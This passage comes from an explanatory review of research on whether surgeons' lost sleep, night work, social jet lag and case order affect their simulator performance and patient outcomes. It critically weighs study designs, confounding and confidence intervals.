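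The researchers also made no power calculation, which estimates how many people a trial needs to detect an effect of a given size. With only 20 surgeons, the trial could easily have missed a moderate increase in errors. The tired sessions took place in the middle of the night and the rested ones in the morning, so the body clock may account for part of the slowing. Whether the cause is the body clock or lost sleep hardly matters for a patient who needs surgery at 2 a.m., but it does matter for one whose surgeon was up all night and operates at 10 a.m. Even in the rested sessions, the surgeons may not have been well rested, since 11 of the 20 generally slept poorly.

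Feeling very tired was linked to using more force. The nine surgeons who said they were very tired had a higher peak force in peg transfer than the other 11 (2.7 newtons against 2.2), and very tired students pressed harder in two tasks. Tiredness may not have caused these differences, though, because participants weren't assigned to feel very tired, and those who did may have handled the instruments more roughly to begin with.

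### Slower, or worse?

In most manual tasks, people can make fewer mistakes by working more slowly. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy tradeoff. Because of it, neither time nor errors alone can show whether a surgeon has lost skill.

Suppose a rested surgeon can finish peg transfer in 142 seconds with two drops, or in 192 seconds with one. If the same surgeon, when tired, takes 192 seconds and still drops two, skill has declined, because the surgeon needed 50 more seconds to keep the error count the same. This may have happened to the Dresden surgeons. Or they may have made so few errors when rested that extra care could not reduce the number further, in which case they slowed down only out of caution.

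The Danish trainees were both slower and less accurate in their hardest task, so a tradeoff between speed and accuracy can't explain their results. Sleep loss and alcohol can impair performance differently. In an experiment by Mohtashami and others, which Banfi and colleagues describe, nine experienced gynecologists worked in a box trainer after less than three hours' sleep, and also after drinking to the legal limit for driving. They were faster after alcohol than after sleep loss but did significantly worse in the most difficult exercise, so measuring only their speed would have made alcohol seem less harmful than sleep loss.

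Reijmerink, van der Laan and colleagues (2023) left times out of their review, *Impact of fatigue in surgeons on performance and patient outcome*, because a faster time can come from less attention to detail as easily as from practice. Without times, however, the review can miss slower work, which may be the main effect of lost sleep on careful surgeons in both real and simulated operations.

Stimulants seem to restore only some abilities. In a trial that Tuwairqi and colleagues describe, sleep-deprived students who took caffeine and taurine regained their normal reaction times but still made more errors on the simulator than when rested. Caffeine may also make surgeons' hands less steady. Banfi and colleagues cite a finding that 200 milligrams increased surgeons' tremor by 33 percent.

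### Does experience protect?

Le and colleagues state that junior surgeons are more susceptible to fatigue than senior ones. The simulator evidence for this is limited. Gerdes and colleagues tested nine attending trauma surgeons and five residents before and after call. Cognitive errors increased less among the attending surgeons, but hand skill declined equally in both groups.

Tsafrir and others compared novices and experts among 26 residents, defining experts as those who had attended at least 20 laparoscopic procedures. In an exercise with an angled camera, sleep loss lengthened the novices' average time from 119 to 136 seconds, or 14 percent, and the experts' from 103 to 112 seconds, or 9 percent. Because even the experts were residents, the experiment could not show how sleep loss affects surgeons with decades of practice.

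In Dresden, the surgeons changed more than the students, the opposite of what we would expect if experience protected against sleep loss. But the groups lost sleep in different ways, and the surgeons had been treating patients all day. Among the surgeons, Bereuter and colleagues found no significant difference by experience, though 20 people are too few to settle the question. The 2020 review of 33 studies found no strong evidence either way.

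Experienced surgeons start from a higher level of skill, but they may or may not lose less of it when short of sleep. Part of the disagreement comes from confusing these two advantages. Tsafrir's tired experts took 112 seconds, which was still faster than the rested novices' 119. A patient might therefore do better with a tired senior surgeon than with a rested beginner, even if sleep loss harms both equally. This does not show that the senior surgeon is fit to operate, since the same surgeon would do better rested.

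Surgeons' experience may also change how tired they feel. In a study of 38 surgeons by Schlosser and others, senior residents felt less sleepy after being on call than interns did after similar amounts of sleep. The Medical Independent (2021) reports that in the Dublin study of 20 doctors, experience reduced the *perceived* effect of sleep loss on some technical skills. A senior surgeon who feels fine may be less likely to ask for help.

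### Ten minutes of a five-hour operation

The Danish trainees slowed on five tasks that took them a total of 51 seconds when rested. The three Dresden tasks took the tired surgeons about ten minutes. Tests this short can show how lost sleep affects someone who has just started a task, but not how it affects them in the fourth hour of an operation. A tired surgeon can make up for sleepiness with effort during a short test, as people can on the shortest versions of the psychomotor vigilance test, especially when the simulator is new and an observer is in the room.

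Short tests also miss rare mistakes. Suppose lapses of attention cause a tired surgeon to make an error once every 20 minutes on average, and a rested surgeon once every 40. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a ten-minute test is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39 percent, for the tired surgeon and 22 percent for the rested one. Among 20 surgeons, about eight would make an error when tired and four when rested, and a trial of that size would usually find no significant difference. Over a five-hour operation, the same rates would give an average of 15 errors for the tired surgeon and seven or eight for the rested one, even if the tired surgeon got no worse as the hours passed.

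A task outside surgery gives some reason to expect that lapses of attention impair manual skill. Piechowski, Kalkoffen and colleagues (2024) had 62 volunteers dock a simulated spacecraft by hand, once after a night without sleep and once after eight hours in bed. Sleep loss made their docking worse, and those whose reactions slowed most on the vigilance test also tended to lose the most accuracy. The researchers thought that the novelty of the task had helped people compensate for sleep loss at the easier levels.

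Testing surgeons at the end of a working day covers more hours, but leaving the operating room gives them a break, and the test is a change of task with nothing unexpected in it. Seven eye surgeons did better on a simulator after a day's operating list than before it, possibly because operating had warmed them up or because they had already taken the test once. *Effect of whole-day work on surgical performance during simulated laparoscopic surgery* (Sevestre, Souron and colleagues, 2024) sets out a larger crossover trial in Nantes, with 29 residents and surgeons, that also measures balance, muscle activity and workload.

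## Do patients fare worse when the surgeon worked the night before?

Hospital records cover whole operations and the days or weeks afterwards, so they can reveal harm that a ten-minute simulator test would miss. But hospitals don't assign tired surgeons to patients at random, and the patients of surgeons who work at night are often sicker to begin with.

### Why the raw figures mislead

Sun and others (2022) used a registry from 20 busy American hospitals to study 498,234 operations that 1,131 attending surgeons performed between 7 a.m. and 5 p.m. from 2010 to 2020. In 13,098 of them (2.6 percent), the surgeon had also operated between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. the night before. The researchers counted patients who died in the hospital or had a major complication (sepsis, pneumonia, heart attack, blood clot or stroke). These outcomes were 4.06 percentage points more common when the surgeon had operated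 the night before, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Operating the day after performing surgery the previous night not associated with adverse patient outcomes* (2022).

This raw gap does not show that tired surgeons harm patients. Surgeons who do transplants or repair injuries are often called in at night, and their daytime patients are at high risk however well the surgeon has slept. When a separate factor, here the type of surgery, is linked to both the suspected cause and the outcome, it can create a false link between them. Statisticians call this confounding. The made-up figures below illustrate it with two surgeons.

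| | Operations after night work | Complications | Other operations | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant surgeon | 100 | 15 | 400 | 60 |
| Hernia surgeon | 50 | 1 | 950 | 19 |
| Both | 150 | 16 (10.7%) | 1,350 | 79 (5.9%) |

The transplant surgeon's patients have complications 15 percent of the time and the hernia surgeon's patients 2 percent, whether or not the surgeon worked the night before. The combined complication rate is still almost five percentage points higher after night work, because the transplant surgeon did two-thirds of those operations but fewer than a third of the others.

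A within-clinician comparison avoids this problem by comparing each surgeon's tired cases with the same surgeon's rested cases. In its simplest form, researchers fit the equation

*y* = *a*ₛ + *b* · *night* + *c* · *x* + error,

where *y* is 1 if the patient died or had a major complication and 0 otherwise. Each surgeon *s* has a separate baseline *a*ₛ, *night* is 1 if the surgeon operated the night before, and *x* stands for the type of operation and the patient's age and illnesses. The number of interest is *b*, the change in risk when the same surgeon has worked the night before. In the table, *b* is zero.

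When Sun and others adjusted for the surgeon, the operation and the patient in this way, the rates were 5.89 percent after night work and 5.87 percent otherwise. The adjustment reduced the gap from 4.06 percentage points to 0.02.

The method accounts only for differences between surgeons and for other factors the researchers recorded. Night work will look more harmful than it is if a surgeon's patients on the morning after a night on call are sicker in ways the records don't show, and safer than it is if the surgeon saves easy cases for those mornings.

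### How much harm could the data hide?

The 95 percent confidence interval around the 0.02-point difference runs from −0.47 to 0.51 points. At the upper end, the rate of death or major complications would rise from 5.87 to 6.38 percent, a relative increase of about 9 percent. That is one more patient harmed in every 200 operations, or about 67 over the 13,098 operations after night work. At the lower end, about 62 fewer patients would be harmed than if the surgeons had not worked the night before.

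So the data almost rule out a harm close to the raw four-point gap, but they don't rule out a small one. The width of the interval implies a standard error of about 0.25 points, which gave the study an 80 percent chance of detecting a true increase of 0.7 points (12 percent in relative terms). It would usually have missed a much smaller increase.

The researchers also looked at surgeons who had operated for six to eight hours during the night and can hardly have slept. Their patients did slightly better, by 0.65 points, but the interval runs from 2.27 points better to 0.97 points worse. The result does not suggest that harm grows with the length of the night's work, but it is too imprecise to rule that out.

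### Planned operations in Ontario

Elective operations allow a fairer test because hospitals usually book them well ahead, and whether an emergency keeps the surgeon up the night before is largely chance. But surgeons know their call dates and can plan a lighter list for the next day, so a good study also compares similar operations.

*Outcomes of Daytime Procedures Performed by Attending Surgeons after Night Work* (Govindarajan and others, 2015) paired each patient whose doctor had treated people after midnight with one who had the same procedure from the same doctor after a night without such work. The study used records of 38,978 patients in Ontario who had one of 12 elective procedures, including hip and knee replacements, hysterectomies and spinal surgery, according to PBS's *Surgeons' late-night work doesn't cause patients harm, study says*. Within 30 days, 22.2 percent of the patients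 whose doctor had worked the night before and 22.4 percent of the others had died, returned to the hospital or had a complication. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.99, with a confidence interval of 0.95 to 1.03. At the upper limit, the rate after night work would be about 22.9 percent, so the study does not rule out an increase of half a percentage point.

2 Minute Medicine's *Sleep deprivation in attending physicians not linked to adverse outcomes in elective daytime surgical procedures* reports that 1.1 percent of patients died whether or not the doctor had worked the night before, and that complication rates were nearly equal. Fewer patients returned to the hospital when the doctor had worked the night before (6.6 percent against 7.1), a difference of borderline significance. Sleep loss is unlikely to explain a lower rate, so chance can evidently produce a gap of that size in a study this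 large.

*Complications of Daytime Elective Laparoscopic Cholecystectomies Performed by Surgeons Who Operated the Night Before* (Vinden, Nash and colleagues, 2013) measured how often surgeons switched from keyhole gallbladder removal to open surgery, an outcome that depends more directly on the surgeon's performance. Surgeons may make this switch, which requires a larger cut, when they meet heavy bleeding or can't make out the anatomy. The study matched each of 2,078 removals after a night of operating with four others by the same surgeon. Surgeons converted 2.2 percent of the operations after night work and 1.9 percent of the others, an odds ratio of 1.18 (confidence interval 0.85 to 1.64).

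At the upper end of that interval, about one more patient in 80 would be converted to an open operation, so the result is less reassuring than it sounds. Conversion is also hard to interpret because it can result from clumsy dissection or from good judgment, and a tired surgeon who fails to see danger might convert too rarely. Accidental injuries would be clearer evidence, and they were slightly less common after night work (0.7 percent versus 0.9 percent), though again the difference was not significant.

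*Impact of fatigue and insufficient sleep on physician and patient outcomes* (Gates, Wingert and colleagues, 2018) combined five studies of about 60,000 patients. The risk of death with a sleep-deprived surgeon was 0.98 times the risk with a rested one (interval 0.84 to 1.15), and the risk of complications after surgery was 0.99 times as high (0.95 to 1.03). The five studies agreed closely, but Govindarajan and others supplied almost two-thirds of the patients, and at least three of the five teams worked in Ontario, so some patients may have been counted twice. Results for complications *during* surgery varied so much that Gates and colleagues chose not to average them.

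### Night work is not the same as lost sleep

Most of these comparisons rely on operating records or billing codes, which, like duty rosters, don't show how much the surgeon slept. In Sun's study, a surgeon who finished a case at 11:30 p.m. and then slept for seven hours counts as having worked the night, and one who stayed up with a sick child counts as rested.

Such mistakes make any real effect look smaller. Suppose 70 percent of surgeons are short of sleep after operating at night, and 20 percent are on other days. The two groups then differ by 50 percentage points in how many surgeons are short of sleep, so the comparison picks up only half of the harm from sleep loss. Under those assumptions, Sun's upper limit of 0.51 points would be compatible with sleep loss raising the risk by about one point, a relative increase of roughly 17 percent.

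Rothschild and others (2009) came closer to measuring sleep. They studied 86 surgeons and 134 obstetrician-gynecologists who had performed a procedure between midnight and 6 a.m. and then worked the next day. They calculated each doctor's sleep opportunity, the time from the end of the night's procedure to the start of the first one in the day. A surgeon who finishes at 2 a.m. and starts again at 7:30 has a sleep opportunity of five and a half hours, but sleeps less than that because it includes the time spent washing, traveling and falling asleep.

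Complications occurred in 5.4 percent of procedures done after night work and 4.9 percent of matched procedures done by the same doctors on other days (odds ratio 1.09, confidence interval 0.84 to 1.41). But among the procedures after night work, the rate was 6.2 percent when the doctor had six hours or less to sleep and 3.4 percent when the doctor had more (odds ratio 1.72, confidence interval 1.02 to 2.89).

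Press accounts garbled this result. HealthLeaders' *Sleepy Surgeons Cause More Errors Than Well-Rested Docs* (2009) reported a 2.7-fold increase, but the rates it gave, 6.2 and 3.4 percent, differ by a factor of 1.8. The 2.7-fold figure may refer to operations excluding births. MDedge's *Sleepy Attending Docs = More OR Complications* reports that after a short sleep opportunity, complications followed 8.5 percent of procedures in the operating room and 3.4 percent in the labor ward. Both outlets also wrote as if the doctors' hours of sleep were known.

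The comparison is weaker than it looks from the odds ratio. Doctors with more than six hours to sleep had fewer complications than the same group of doctors had on days without night work, 3.4 percent against 4.9. Night work followed by a decent rest can't plausibly make a surgeon better than usual. At the ordinary rate, the 559 procedures in the long-rest group would have led to about 27 complications instead of 19, and the contrast with the short-rest group would have been much smaller. The types of case may also have differed, because a doctor gets a long rest when the night's procedure ends early or the next one starts late, and neither happens at random. With only 19 complications in the long-rest group, I would not base a six-hour rule on this comparison.

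Chu, Stitt, Fox and colleagues (2011), in *Prospective evaluation of consultant surgeon sleep deprivation and outcomes*, recorded how long surgeons had actually slept. Six heart surgeons at a Canadian hospital reported their hours before 4,047 operations. NEJM's *Sleep Deprivation Not as Bad as We Think for Cardiac Surgeons* (2011) gives the results:

| Surgeon's sleep | Operations | Deaths | Major complications, observed ÷ expected |
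|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 hours | 83 | 3.6% | 1.20 |
| 3–6 hours | 1,595 | 2.8% | 0.95 |
| More than 6 hours | 2,369 | 3.4% | 1.07 |

None of the differences was significant. The last column shows the actual number of complications divided by the number predicted from the patients' risks, so it accounts for how sick the patients were but not for differences among the six surgeons.

This is useful evidence that operating after three to six hours of sleep does little harm, but it is almost no evidence about surgeons who slept less than three hours. Three patients died in that group's 83 operations (3.6 percent), which is consistent with a true death rate anywhere from about 1 to 10 percent. Health Imaging's *AoS: Cardiac surgery outcomes unaffected by surgeons lack of sleep* reports that the study had more than 90 percent power to detect a four-percentage-point difference in complications. That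 could be true for the two large groups. But if one patient in eight has a major complication, comparing the 83 operations with the best-rested group would detect a four-point rise only about one time in five.

### Canceled cases and watchful colleagues

Surgeons who feel unfit to operate may postpone a case, pass it to a colleague or pick a simpler one. Registries and billing records list only the operations that took place, so the worst-affected surgeons may be missing from the data. HealthDay's headline, *Sleep-Deprived Surgeons Appear to Be Self-Regulating Well*, reflects this interpretation of the Ontario result. If it is right, the null results come from a system in which surgeons can step back, and they do not show that it is safe to make an exhausted surgeon operate.

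Surgeons may not often postpone operations because they are tired. In Rothschild's study, they had six hours or less to sleep before 70 percent of the procedures they performed after night work. According to HealthLeaders, the researchers thought that attending surgeons might be less willing than residents to postpone, even when they knew they were less alert. Surgeons who misjudge their own fatigue would also be poor at choosing which cases to cancel. They seem more likely to choose simpler cases than to cancel. Sun and others found that operations after night work were 4.7 minutes shorter, after adjusting for the type of operation, as would be expected if surgeons had kept the easier patients for those days.

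The rest of the team may also catch a tired surgeon's slips. Chu and colleagues called heart surgery a "team sport" and suggested that residents, nurses and other staff make up for what the surgeon misses. The null results would still be right, since an error caught in time does not harm the patient, but they would depend on the other people in the room, who may be tired too. In a 2026 study of anesthesiologists who had worked at least 16 hours without a break, the main combined outcome was no worse but more patients died, according to ReachMD's *Extended Anesthesiologist Work Periods and Postoperative Outcomes* (2026).

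### Observers in the operating room

Quan and colleagues observed operations by 60 attending surgeons from eight hospitals, which made it possible to see problems before other staff corrected them. Most of the surgeons were general surgeons, surgical subspecialists or obstetrician-gynecologists. Each contributed up to five operations post-call, defined as after at least two hours of clinical work between midnight and 7 a.m., and up to five after nights without duty. The reported total is 362 operations, but the two groups, 150 and 210, add up to 360. Cesarean sections and hernia repairs were the most common.

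Two observers watched each operation, a physician and a specialist in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and with one another. The researchers didn't tell the observers whether the surgeon had been on call, and asked the surgeons not to mention it. The physician noted errors such as unrecognized bleeding or an accidental cut through a structure. Two other doctors, also unaware of the surgeon's call status, then judged each event. Surgeons, nurses and anesthesiologists could report errors as well, and the team searched the charts for any that had been missed.

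The surgeons had slept an average of 4.98 hours post-call and 6.68 hours otherwise. The researchers found no significant difference in errors, but errors were so rare that the study could hardly have detected one. Many later accounts leave out this limitation. The estimated error rate was 3.16 times as high post-call, with an interval from 0.62 to 16.0, which is consistent with both a one-third drop in errors and a tenfold rise. Quan and colleagues had chosen the study's size expecting many more errors. The observers also stood back from the table, often could not see into the wound, and depended partly on hearing the team discuss what had gone wrong.

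The ratings of non-technical skills are more informative because every operation received some. The human-factors observer used NOTSS (Non-Technical Skills for Surgeons), a scale from the Royal College of Surgeons of Edinburgh that runs from 1 (poor) to 4 (good). One of its four categories is situation awareness, which means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what may come next. The table shows the share of operations in which the surgeon earned the top rating.

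| Skill | Not on call | Post-call | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | 80.6% | 63.4% | < 0.001 |
| Decision-making | 90.1% | 81.7% | 0.011 |
| Communication and teamwork | 69.7% | 61.3% | 0.043 |
| Leadership | 68.7% | 63.4% | 0.158 |

The contrast was sharper at the bottom of the scale, where observers rated situation awareness as marginal or poor in 4 of 201 operations (2 percent) after nights off and 18 of 142 (13 percent) post-call. This difference followed a loss of only 1.7 hours' sleep. Situation awareness is the skill closest to sustained attention, so the result fits what laboratory studies of sleep loss would predict.

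Fatigue may not explain the whole difference. Events that reflected the difficulty or complexity of the procedure were three times as common in the post-call operations, and a surgeon struggling with a hard case may look less aware of their surroundings than one doing a routine repair. The post-call comparison adjusted for the hospital and for residents' involvement, but not for difficulty. Observers may also have guessed from surgeons' faces who had been up all night.

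When the researchers analyzed hours of sleep instead of call status, and adjusted for events in the operating room, only communication and teamwork were significantly linked to sleep. Each extra hour of sleep raised the odds of a higher rating by 20 percent. The links with situation awareness and decision-making were in the same direction but not statistically significant, although the paper's summary presents them as findings. Disagreements and misunderstandings within the team also became about 20 percent less frequent with each extra hour the surgeon had slept.

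Quan and colleagues have only weak evidence for their suggestion that the surgeons avoided errors by working more slowly, as the surgeons in Dresden seem to have done on the simulator. Operating time was unrelated to hours of sleep. The link between low alertness ratings and longer operations came mainly from 19 vascular operations and was not significant without them. Larger studies don't show slowing either. Gates and colleagues pooled operating times from four studies and found a difference of less than ten seconds between sleep-deprived and rested surgeons, and Sun's surgeons were slightly quicker after night work. If tired surgeons protect their patients, they probably don't do it by working more slowly.

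### Social jet lag

Pascal and others (2026) asked whether the timing of surgeons' sleep matters more than its length. They measured social jet lag, the shift in sleep timing between workdays and free days. A surgeon who sleeps from 11 p.m. to 6 a.m. on workdays has a midpoint of sleep at 2:30 a.m. If the same surgeon sleeps from 1 to 10 a.m. on free days, the midpoint moves to 5:30 a.m. The social jet lag is three hours, and going back to work is a little like flying east across three time zones.

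For over a year, 38 attending surgeons at four French university hospitals wore motion sensors that tracked their sleep. They slept an average of 6 hours 37 minutes on workdays and 7 hours 42 minutes on free days, and their median social jet lag, the shift in sleep timing between workdays and free days, was 51 minutes, according to the limbic. The researchers compared the outcomes of 7,117 operations with each surgeon's sleep over the previous 30 days. In about one operation in five, the patient died, had a severe complication, needed another operation or stayed unusually long in intensive care.

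The risk of such an event was 36 percent higher when the surgeon's social jet lag was two hours or more than when it was under one hour (interval 4 to 69 percent). Hours of sleep, working hours and the number of night shifts did not predict outcomes. This fits the null results on night work, but the finding on social jet lag is fragile.

Only seven surgeons ever had two hours or more of social jet lag, and they performed 342 operations in that state. At the overall rate, about 68 of those patients would have had a major adverse event. A 36 percent increase adds about 24, or three to four per surgeon. If the risk score did not fully reflect how ill patients were, a run of difficult patients for two or three of the seven surgeons could account for much of that increase. The analysis modeled each surgeon's baseline as a random effect, which assumes that baselines are unrelated to sleep habits,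 an assumption that a strict within-clinician comparison does not need.

Patients did no worse when the surgeon's social jet lag was between one and two hours than when it was under one. If irregular sleep timing caused the complications, some harm should have appeared in that range. Outcomes also did not worsen when a surgeon's sleep midpoint, another measure of irregular sleep, varied by an hour or more from day to day. Surgeons with burnout had more social jet lag than their colleagues (a median of 75 minutes versus 52), so exhaustion or trouble at home could explain both the sleep pattern and the complications.

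Researchers seem to have tested the same group of surgeons for several other influences, including stress at the start of an operation (*Association Between Surgeon Stress and Major Surgical Complications*) and earlier work that day (*Influence of the Surgeon's First Operation of the Day on Patient Outcomes*). If five factors have no effect and each is tested independently at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one significant result is 23 percent. Commentators quoted in the limbic called the findings a "wake-up call", but researchers should first test them in a second group of surgeons.

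### Why simulators and hospitals disagree

Reijmerink and colleagues reviewed 110 studies of real operations and 24 of simulated ones. Patients did worse when the surgeon was tired in 39 of the hospital studies, or 35 percent. Fatigue made no discernible difference in 53, patients did better in nine, and the results were mixed in the other nine. Tired surgeons did worse in 11 of the simulator studies, or 46 percent.

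By this count, laboratory and hospital results differ less than is commonly thought. With only 24 simulator studies, the difference between 46 percent of them and 35 percent of hospital studies could easily be chance. The contrast is greater for individual outcomes. Of the 1,068 reported in the hospital studies, only 134, or 12.5 percent, were worse with fatigue. Chance alone would make about 27 significantly worse, so something else must explain the rest, but it need not be fatigue. In 86 of the 110 studies, the only measure of fatigue was the time of day of the operation, and patients who have surgery at night differ from those who have it by day.

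None of the hospital studies measured fatigue directly, whereas 13 of the simulator studies used validated questionnaires. Reijmerink and colleagues argue that the lack of direct measurement could by itself hide a real effect, for the same reason that billing codes do.

They also suggest that surgeons try harder when a patient's life is at stake, and that this effort protects the patient but strains the surgeon and eventually leads to burnout. Sleep-deprived students on a simulator did report a higher mental workload for the same performance. Extra effort would also fit what Quan and colleagues saw, if tired surgeons focused on the operation and had less attention left for the rest of the room. But nobody has measured surgeons' effort in real operations after a night on call and compared it with their results, so this remains a reasonable guess.

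The explanation best supported by arithmetic is that deaths and complications are too coarse a measure, since they also depend on the patient's illness, the rest of the team and the nursing afterwards. Suppose the surgeon's performance decides one in ten of these outcomes. Since 5.87 percent of Sun's patients died or had a major complication, the surgeon's share would be 0.59 percentage points. If fatigue raised that share by half, the total would rise by 0.29 points, well within the confidence interval. The share would have to rise by 87 percent to reach the interval's upper limit, or by about 35 percent if the surgeon decides one outcome in four.

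Nobody knows the true share, and it must vary between a hernia repair and a liver transplant. Reijmerink and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure surgeons' fatigue and track their instruments during real operations, which would reveal slower or less steady movements even when the patient was unharmed.

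## Does the hour of the operation, or its place in the day's list, change the outcome?

Most hospital studies use the time of the operation as a proxy for surgeon fatigue, but surgeons who start at the same hour may have worked and slept different amounts. A gallbladder removal at 4 p.m. may be the surgeon's fifth operation of the day or the first on an afternoon list. One at 3 a.m. is usually an emergency, and the surgeon may have slept until the phone rang or been working since the previous morning. Patients, their body clocks and the staff on duty also differ with the hour.

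### Late in the working day

Researchers at Duke University Medical Center examined whether problems with anesthesia depended on the hour when care began. They used records of 90,159 procedures from 2000 to 2004, in which anesthesia staff had logged problems themselves. Five anesthesiologists sorted the types of problem into errors, harm to the patient, and other adverse events that might reflect error or harm. After the researchers adjusted for the patient's health, the type of procedure and how busy the operating rooms were, the chance of an event in the "other" group rose from 1.0 percent at 9 a.m. to 4.2 percent at 4 p.m. The odds ratios from the same analysis imply a smaller rise, of about threefold.

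Most of these events were not obviously caused by a tired anesthesiologist. About half of the "other" group concerned pain control, and nausea and vomiting made up more than a third of the harm group. When these two problems were excluded, the hour no longer had a significant effect within the working day. Patients' sensitivity to pain varies over the day. Errors would be the best evidence of fatigue, but there were only 31, too few to compare hour by hour.

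Other conditions also changed at Duke in the late afternoon. Some of the supervising anesthesiologists went home, and those who stayed had more rooms to cover. Delays affected about 5 percent of morning cases but 30 percent of late-afternoon ones. Staff may also have logged more problems when they were about to hand a patient to a colleague. Operations that started at 7 a.m. went worse than those that started at 9 a.m. A change of teams might explain this difference, but accumulated work cannot, because fresh staff had just arrived at 7 a.m.

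*Time of day is associated with postoperative morbidity* (2008) covers 144,740 non-emergency general and vascular operations in US veterans' hospitals. Compared with operations that started between 7 a.m. and 4 p.m., the odds of a complication were 25 percent higher for those that started between 4 and 6 p.m. and 60 percent higher for those that started between 6 and 11 p.m. If 10 percent of the daytime patients had complications, the rates for the two later periods would be about 12 and 15 percent. Death rates did not differ significantly after adjustment.

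The rise is steep, but it begins when the regular working day ends and hospitals have fewer staff. An operation that starts at 8 p.m. is also seldom routine, even if nobody calls it an emergency, because someone has usually decided that it shouldn't wait until morning.

A-Lai, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Whether the start time of elective lung surgery impacts perioperative outcomes*, made a cleaner comparison. At their hospital in Chengdu, surgeons did not swap during the day, and the patients before and after 4 p.m. were similar. Complications followed 19 of 295 early operations (6.4 percent) and 6 of 103 late ones (5.8 percent). They conclude that patients need not worry about their place on the list. With only 25 complications, though, the odds of a complication after 4 p.m. could be anywhere from about a third to more than twice the odds earlier in the day.

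### A heart with its own clock

In a French study of aortic valve replacement, afternoon patients did better than morning patients, whereas they should do worse if a day's work tires surgeons enough to harm patients. Surgeons stop the heart for this operation, which cuts off the blood supply to its muscle, and the muscle is damaged further when the blood returns. *Daytime variation of perioperative myocardial injury in cardiac surgery* (2017) compares 596 patients in Lille, matched in pairs so that the morning and afternoon groups were alike. In the 500 days after surgery, heart attacks, admissions for heart failure and cardiovascular deaths occurred at half the rate in the afternoon group (hazard ratio 0.50, confidence interval 0.32 to 0.77).

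The researchers then randomly assigned another 88 patients to morning or afternoon surgery. The afternoon patients released 21 percent less troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. To find out why, the researchers deprived samples of human heart muscle of oxygen in the laboratory, then restored the oxygen. The muscle's tolerance varied between morning and afternoon, and the activity of Rev-Erbα, part of the cells' internal clock, was highest in the morning. In mouse hearts, deleting the Rev-Erbα gene or blocking the protein it encodes reduced the damage at the time of day when the animals wake. A surgeon's alertness could not have affected the laboratory tests, so the proposed cause lies in the patient's heart.

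This mechanism may be real but make little difference to patients. Cochrane's *Does the time of day when heart surgery is performed influence patient outcomes?* found only one randomized trial in a search up to January 2025, the one from Lille. Nobody in that trial died in the hospital, and heart attack rates did not clearly differ between the groups.

Kitchen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Time of day of cardiac surgery and postoperative outcomes in the UK*, analyzed 24,068 planned heart operations. Compared with starts between 7 and 10 a.m., the hazard ratio for cardiovascular death was 1.09 in the early afternoon (interval 0.96 to 1.23) and 1.12 in the late afternoon (0.98 to 1.28). Cardiovascular death or readmission for heart failure, which is closer to the outcome measured in Lille, was also not less common in the afternoon. These results rule out a general halving of risk in the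 afternoon, although only 17 percent of the patients had an aortic valve operation alone.

Kitchen and colleagues instead highlight starts between 10 a.m. and noon, which had a hazard ratio of 1.18 (1.00 to 1.39). The hour itself was probably not responsible. British heart surgeons usually do one operation in the morning and one in the afternoon, so an 11 a.m. start may follow a delay or a long preparation. These patients had the highest predicted risk, and more of them had undergone heart surgery before. Adjusting for a risk score and the time without blood flow to the heart reduced the excess hazard from 39 to 18 percent, and a more detailed score might have reduced it further. Deaths from all causes did not differ significantly.

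Children's heart surgery resembles the Lille result more closely. In *Daytime variation of in-hospital mortality and low cardiac output syndrome*, an analysis of 22,573 children, 14.8 percent of those whose operations began at 9 a.m. died in the hospital or had a heart that pumped too little blood afterwards, compared with 7.8 percent of those whose operations began at 4 p.m. After adjustment, the odds of these outcomes were still 32 percent lower at 4 p.m. than at 8 a.m. But an operation that begins at 4 p.m. is seldom the first on the list, and surgeons often put the most dangerous operations first. It is therefore unclear from the hour alone whether the child's body clock, the surgeon's earlier work or the choice of cases made the difference.

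### First case or fourth?

In *Influence of the Surgeon's First Operation of the Day on Patient Outcomes*, Dagnino and colleagues followed 44 surgeons in Lyon through 7,979 elective operations. For each one, they added up the minutes the surgeon had already spent operating that day, from incision to closure. A major complication, a reoperation, a long stay in intensive care or death followed 20.7 percent of the first operations of the day and 12.5 percent of later ones. After adjustment for the patient's risk and the surgeon's age and academic rank, later patients had 0.85 times the risk of first patients (interval 0.76 to 0.95), or about three fewer bad outcomes per 100 operations.

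Dagnino and colleagues suggest that surgeons warm up, as athletes do. They cite evidence that trainees perform better at keyhole surgery after practicing basic techniques on a simulator, and propose a room near the operating rooms where surgeons could practice before their first case. In *First Operation of the Day May Be Associated with Worse Patient Outcomes* (2026), the American College of Surgeons shared the idea with its members but cautioned that surgeons may schedule their hardest cases first.

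In Lyon, the harder cases clearly came first. First operations lasted an average of 125 minutes and later ones 72, and the first patients had more illnesses. Adjusting for the recorded differences shrank the gap from 8.2 percentage points to 3.1, and small unrecorded differences in difficulty could account for the rest. Suppose an unrecorded feature, such as a tumor stuck to a blood vessel, doubles the risk. If 30 percent of first patients have it and only 10 percent of later ones do, then even with no warm-up effect, later patients will have 1.1 ÷ 1.3, or about 0.85, times the risk of first patients.

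The more detailed results are easier to explain by scheduling than by warm-up. The first patient was at higher risk only when the list started before noon, although a surgeon whose list starts at 1 p.m. has not warmed up either. Warm-up could explain this only if surgeons are especially slow to get going in the morning. The risk also kept falling from the first case to the second, the third and beyond. A list that runs from hardest to easiest would produce this steady decline, whereas a surgeon should be warmed up after a case or two. Dagnino and colleagues instead interpret the decline as a dose-response relationship, in which more warming up brings more benefit.

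Some evidence does favor warm-up. The first patient tended to do worse at every level of surgical complexity, and the difference was larger for short operations and not apparent in heart and lung surgery. Warm-up could produce this pattern, because a cold start affects a larger share of a 40-minute operation than of a five-hour one. However, only 388 of the 1,073 heart and lung operations came later in the surgeon's day, so the study may have missed a modest difference there. Like the study of social jet lag, it was not a strict within-clinician comparison. Scheduling probably explains most of the gap, and a trial would have to randomize the order of cases to show whether warm-up explains any of it.

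Even if the warm-up effect is real, surgeons may still tire. The group with the most earlier work included anyone who had already operated for at least 90 minutes, so it combined surgeons who had done one medium-length case with surgeons who had operated all day.

*Outcome differences between surgeons performing first and subsequent coronary artery bypass grafting* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) compared bypasses that came first in the surgeon's day with those that followed other procedures. In contrast to the findings above, adverse events, heart attacks and strokes were more common in the later operations, according to AHRQ, a US government agency for health research. Dagnino and colleagues report that this difference appeared in bypasses on a beating heart but not in those done with a heart-lung machine.

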